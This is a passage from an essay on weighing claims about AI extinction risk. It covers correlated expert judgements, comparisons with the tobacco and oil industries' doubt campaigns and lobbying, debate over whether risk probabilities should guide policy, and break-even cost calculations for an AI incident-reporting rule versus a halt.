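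Most experts' errors are partly correlated. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that *n* people whose errors have a correlation of *r* are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The earlier example of fifty advocates uses this formula.

At a correlation of 0.2, ten opinions count as 3.6 independent ones, a hundred count as 4.8 and a thousand count as 5.0. Adding people never takes the total above 1/*r*, which here is 5. A petition that grows from 1,000 names to 100,000 may show greater public support, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence that the petition is right.

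Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects measured correlations between experts' judgements. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. In other studies the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures can't be used directly in the formula, which needs the correlation between errors, because forecasts may agree simply because they are all accurate. But they suggest that 0.2 is not an extreme assumption.

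In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts agree more when they use closely related pieces of information and weight them similarly. AI researchers read many of the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, whether they are worried or not. Broomell and Budescu also describe earlier work showing that the most helpful new adviser is one unlike the existing ones, even if that person is less accurate individually than other candidates. An official who has already heard from five machine-learning professors would probably learn more from a specialist in industrial accidents than from a sixth professor.

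The formula is for averaging numerical estimates from equally reliable people, so it fits signatures only loosely. It also doesn't mean that a shorter list is better. Goldman argues that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another, but a layperson often has little evidence about either.

### Companies that manufactured doubt

Both sides compare their opponents to industries that misled the public. Advocates usually mention tobacco and oil. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2011) describes how a loose group of scientists with ties to politics and industry spent four decades disputing well-established findings. Some of the same people cast doubt on evidence that smoking causes cancer, that coal smoke causes acid rain, that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer and, later, that the planet is warming.

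In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for more openness from AI companies by citing the history of the tobacco and oil industries. In 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed that smoking was harmful. When the government first required a warning on cigarette packs, in 1966, the companies lobbied to keep it to a single line. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

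Governor Newsom asked for this work in the month he vetoed SB 1047, and Li, one of the three people who led the work, had opposed the bill. By the arithmetic above, a call for openness from that group deserves more attention than the same call from the bill's sponsors. Bommasani and colleagues add that they are not suggesting AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies.

Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) tried to make such comparisons more systematic in *The science of spin*, which lists 28 tactics used by five organisations and industries known for manufacturing doubt, including tobacco, coal and sugar. All five attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated or absolute language, and sought influence over government. Goldberg and Vandenberg consider these five tactics the strongest sign that doubt is manufactured.

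That conclusion is doubtful because the study included no honest campaigns for comparison. Honest scientists also criticise study designs, and honest campaigners also recruit famous supporters and lobby governments. If every dishonest campaign and 90 percent of honest ones use a tactic, it is only about 1.1 times as common among dishonest campaigns, so seeing it is weak evidence of dishonesty. Safety advocates have famous signatories and fund fellows in government offices, so a hostile reader could find several of the tactics on their side too. Better signs of dishonesty are misrepresenting data and suppressing incriminating information, the second of which four of the five groups did.

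### Companies that welcomed rules

Opponents of AI rules prefer a different precedent, in which a large company supports regulation that its smaller rivals can't survive. Tobacco provides an example of this too. According to research cited in *Thank You for Regulating* (2014), Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, had been "aggressively pursuing" regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 2000. Congress passed a law authorizing it in 2009. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* reported that Philip Morris's competitors opposed the law and complained that it would strengthen the market leader. Advertising restrictions do little harm to a well-known brand but make it hard for a new one to become known.

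The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* calculated that Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, had spent $83 million of the tobacco industry's $155 million in lobbying since 2003. Both outlets tend to oppose regulation, but their opinions don't affect the competitors' opposition or the lobbying totals.

The law also stopped states from setting their own standards for tobacco products. *Compromise or Capitulation?* describes this kind of pre-emption as a key industry strategy, and points out that states could require safer, less flammable cigarettes only because federal law had not prevented them. The AI super PAC Leading the Future also wants one national law to override state laws, but it campaigns for light rules, whereas Philip Morris accepted fairly heavy ones.

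Health campaigners also supported the 2009 law, even though one conceded that it might help Philip Morris. A rule can protect both the public and a dominant company, so a rule that would benefit a company is not necessarily bad.

### Telling the two histories apart

The best evidence of manufactured doubt is a gap between what a company knows in private and what it tells the public. Internal documents exposed that gap at the tobacco and oil companies, often decades later. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and incident reports could expose it sooner at AI companies. For example, a company might tell legislators that a danger is hypothetical after its own tests have found signs of it. Another warning sign is a company asking for more evidence while opposing rules that would produce such evidence.

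The comparison with tobacco companies does not fit AI companies well, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have publicly endorsed the claim that their products could cause extinction. No tobacco executive of the 1950s did anything similar. But companies that admit a general danger can still hide particular test results or offer voluntary promises to avoid binding rules. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements did not work and promoted them partly to prevent mandatory regulation. OpenAI relied on voluntary commitments in its letter against SB 1047, but without comparable documents nobody can say whether it had the same purpose.

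Comparing what a rule would cost each developer can help show whether a company supports it because it would shut out rivals. A $2 million audit adds 2 percent to the cost of a $100 million model and 0.02 percent to the cost of a $10 billion one. The larger developer therefore has a reason to support a rule that covers both, but that reason mostly disappears if the smaller one is exempt, as under SB 1047's threshold. It also helps to check whether the company still supports the rule when legislators add a duty that would cost it more than its rivals, and whether small competitors object to the rule itself or only to its paperwork.

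Advocates should face an equivalent test. If a campaign group told its donors that extinction was unlikely but told legislators that it was imminent, that would be as damning as the oil companies' documents. No such evidence has emerged about the main safety groups, but nobody has been able to search their files as thoroughly as courts searched the tobacco industry's.

### Should extinction probabilities guide policy?

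An official who weighs every witness fairly may still be left with estimates ranging from nearly zero to above 90 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore such numbers. They hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants burdensome rules must be able to justify the probability behind them.

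Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to estimate a risk. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12 percent or more and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

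A good track record wouldn't solve the problem, because ordinary scoring barely lowers the scores of forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts except that they never go below 1 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

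They also argue that officials who trust any of these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because trained forecasters usually do better than specialists. Results from the 2022 tournament have since weakened that argument, since superforecasters did no better than specialists overall and did worse on AI.

AI Impacts replies that governments have to guess, because allowing companies to build more powerful AI and stopping them both require a judgment about whether the risk is low enough. It thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official who decides. It accepts that the estimates are rough, and would rather they prompt more careful research than have officials act on the exact figures.

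The reply is right that refusing to give a number doesn't remove the bet. Narayanan and Kapoor make their own bet when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected under the essay that uncertainty should count against that claim too. But the reply doesn't make the 5 percent estimate any more reliable, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a good alternative for governments, which is to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

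### How high the risk has to be

One way to find such policies is to calculate how high the risk must be for a rule to be worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the fraction of the risk that the rule removes and *C* the rule's cost. The expected benefit is *p* × *r* × *L*, which exceeds the cost when *p* is greater than *C*/(*rL*).

Valuing each of eight billion lives at $1 million puts the loss from human extinction at $8 quadrillion. Suppose a rule requiring AI companies to report incidents costs $1 billion and removes 1 percent of the risk, while a worldwide halt to advanced AI costs $100 trillion and removes 25 percent of it. These costs and effects are again invented. The last column shows the same calculation for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

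| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Pays if the chance of extinction is above | Pays if the chance of losing a tenth of humanity is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | $1 billion | 1 percent | 0.00125 percent (1 in 80,000) | 0.0125 percent |
| Halt | $100 trillion | 25 percent | 5 percent | 50 percent |

Expert disagreement about extinction risk hardly affects the case for the reporting rule. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 percent is about 300 times the break-even point for extinction, and even the 0.12 percent estimate from the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration is nearly 100 times that point. On these figures, only people with extremely low estimates, such as LeCun or the members of the public who answered 1 in 30 million, would reject the rule.

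Whether the halt is justified depends on which estimate of the risk is right. The break-even point is 5 percent, which is also the median in the AI Impacts survey, although the survey's figure includes disempowerment as well as extinction. The superforecasters would reject the halt, while most of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 would accept it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 10 percent chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity this century if progress is rapid. Preventing those deaths would justify the halt on its own only if the chance were at least 50 percent, but a halt would also reduce the risk of extinction, and a full calculation would add the two benefits.

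The results depend on *r* as much as on *p*, and nobody has surveyed experts about *r*. If the halt removed only 5 percent of the risk, perhaps because some countries ignored it, the break-even point would rise to 25 percent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, *r* is negative and no probability of extinction could justify the halt. The reporting rule needs to remove much less of the risk to be justified. If it removed only one ten-thousandth, its break-even point would be 0.125 percent, a third of the superforecasters' estimate.

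A low break-even point is also easy to abuse. A $1 billion programme to detect hostile aliens would pass the same test if someone could show that it removed 1 percent of a 1-in-80,000 risk. People who propose a cheap rule therefore still have to explain how it would reduce the risk. For a reporting rule, the explanation is that regulators and other companies could learn from a small accident before a larger one happened. Someone who puts a much higher price on extinction, for example by counting all the people who might otherwise have been born, can make almost any rule pass. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists.

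Governments have used calculations like this before. Bommasani and colleagues cite the British government's Stern Review of climate change, which estimated that inaction would cost at least 5 percent of world output a year and cutting emissions about 1 percent. But the Stern Review could draw on measurements of warming and tested climate models.

The AI calculation leaves out several harms and benefits. A halt would delay new medicines, and the deaths of people waiting for them should count against it. A reporting rule might prevent smaller accidents and would give governments better information for later decisions, so it would be worth more than the table shows. The calculation also doesn't account for who pays, so a rule that ruined a few small firms would look the same as one that cost every large company a little. It assigns no value to avoiding a future in which everyone survives but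 machines make the decisions. A rule that passes the test may still not be the best use of the money, since $1 billion spent on preventing pandemics might save more lives.

The probability is also hard to define. With asteroids, one can estimate the chance of a collision if nobody acts, then estimate how much a defence would reduce it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such starting point, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Two experts who both say 5 percent may be assuming very different amounts of effort by companies and governments, but both answers would enter the formula as the same number.
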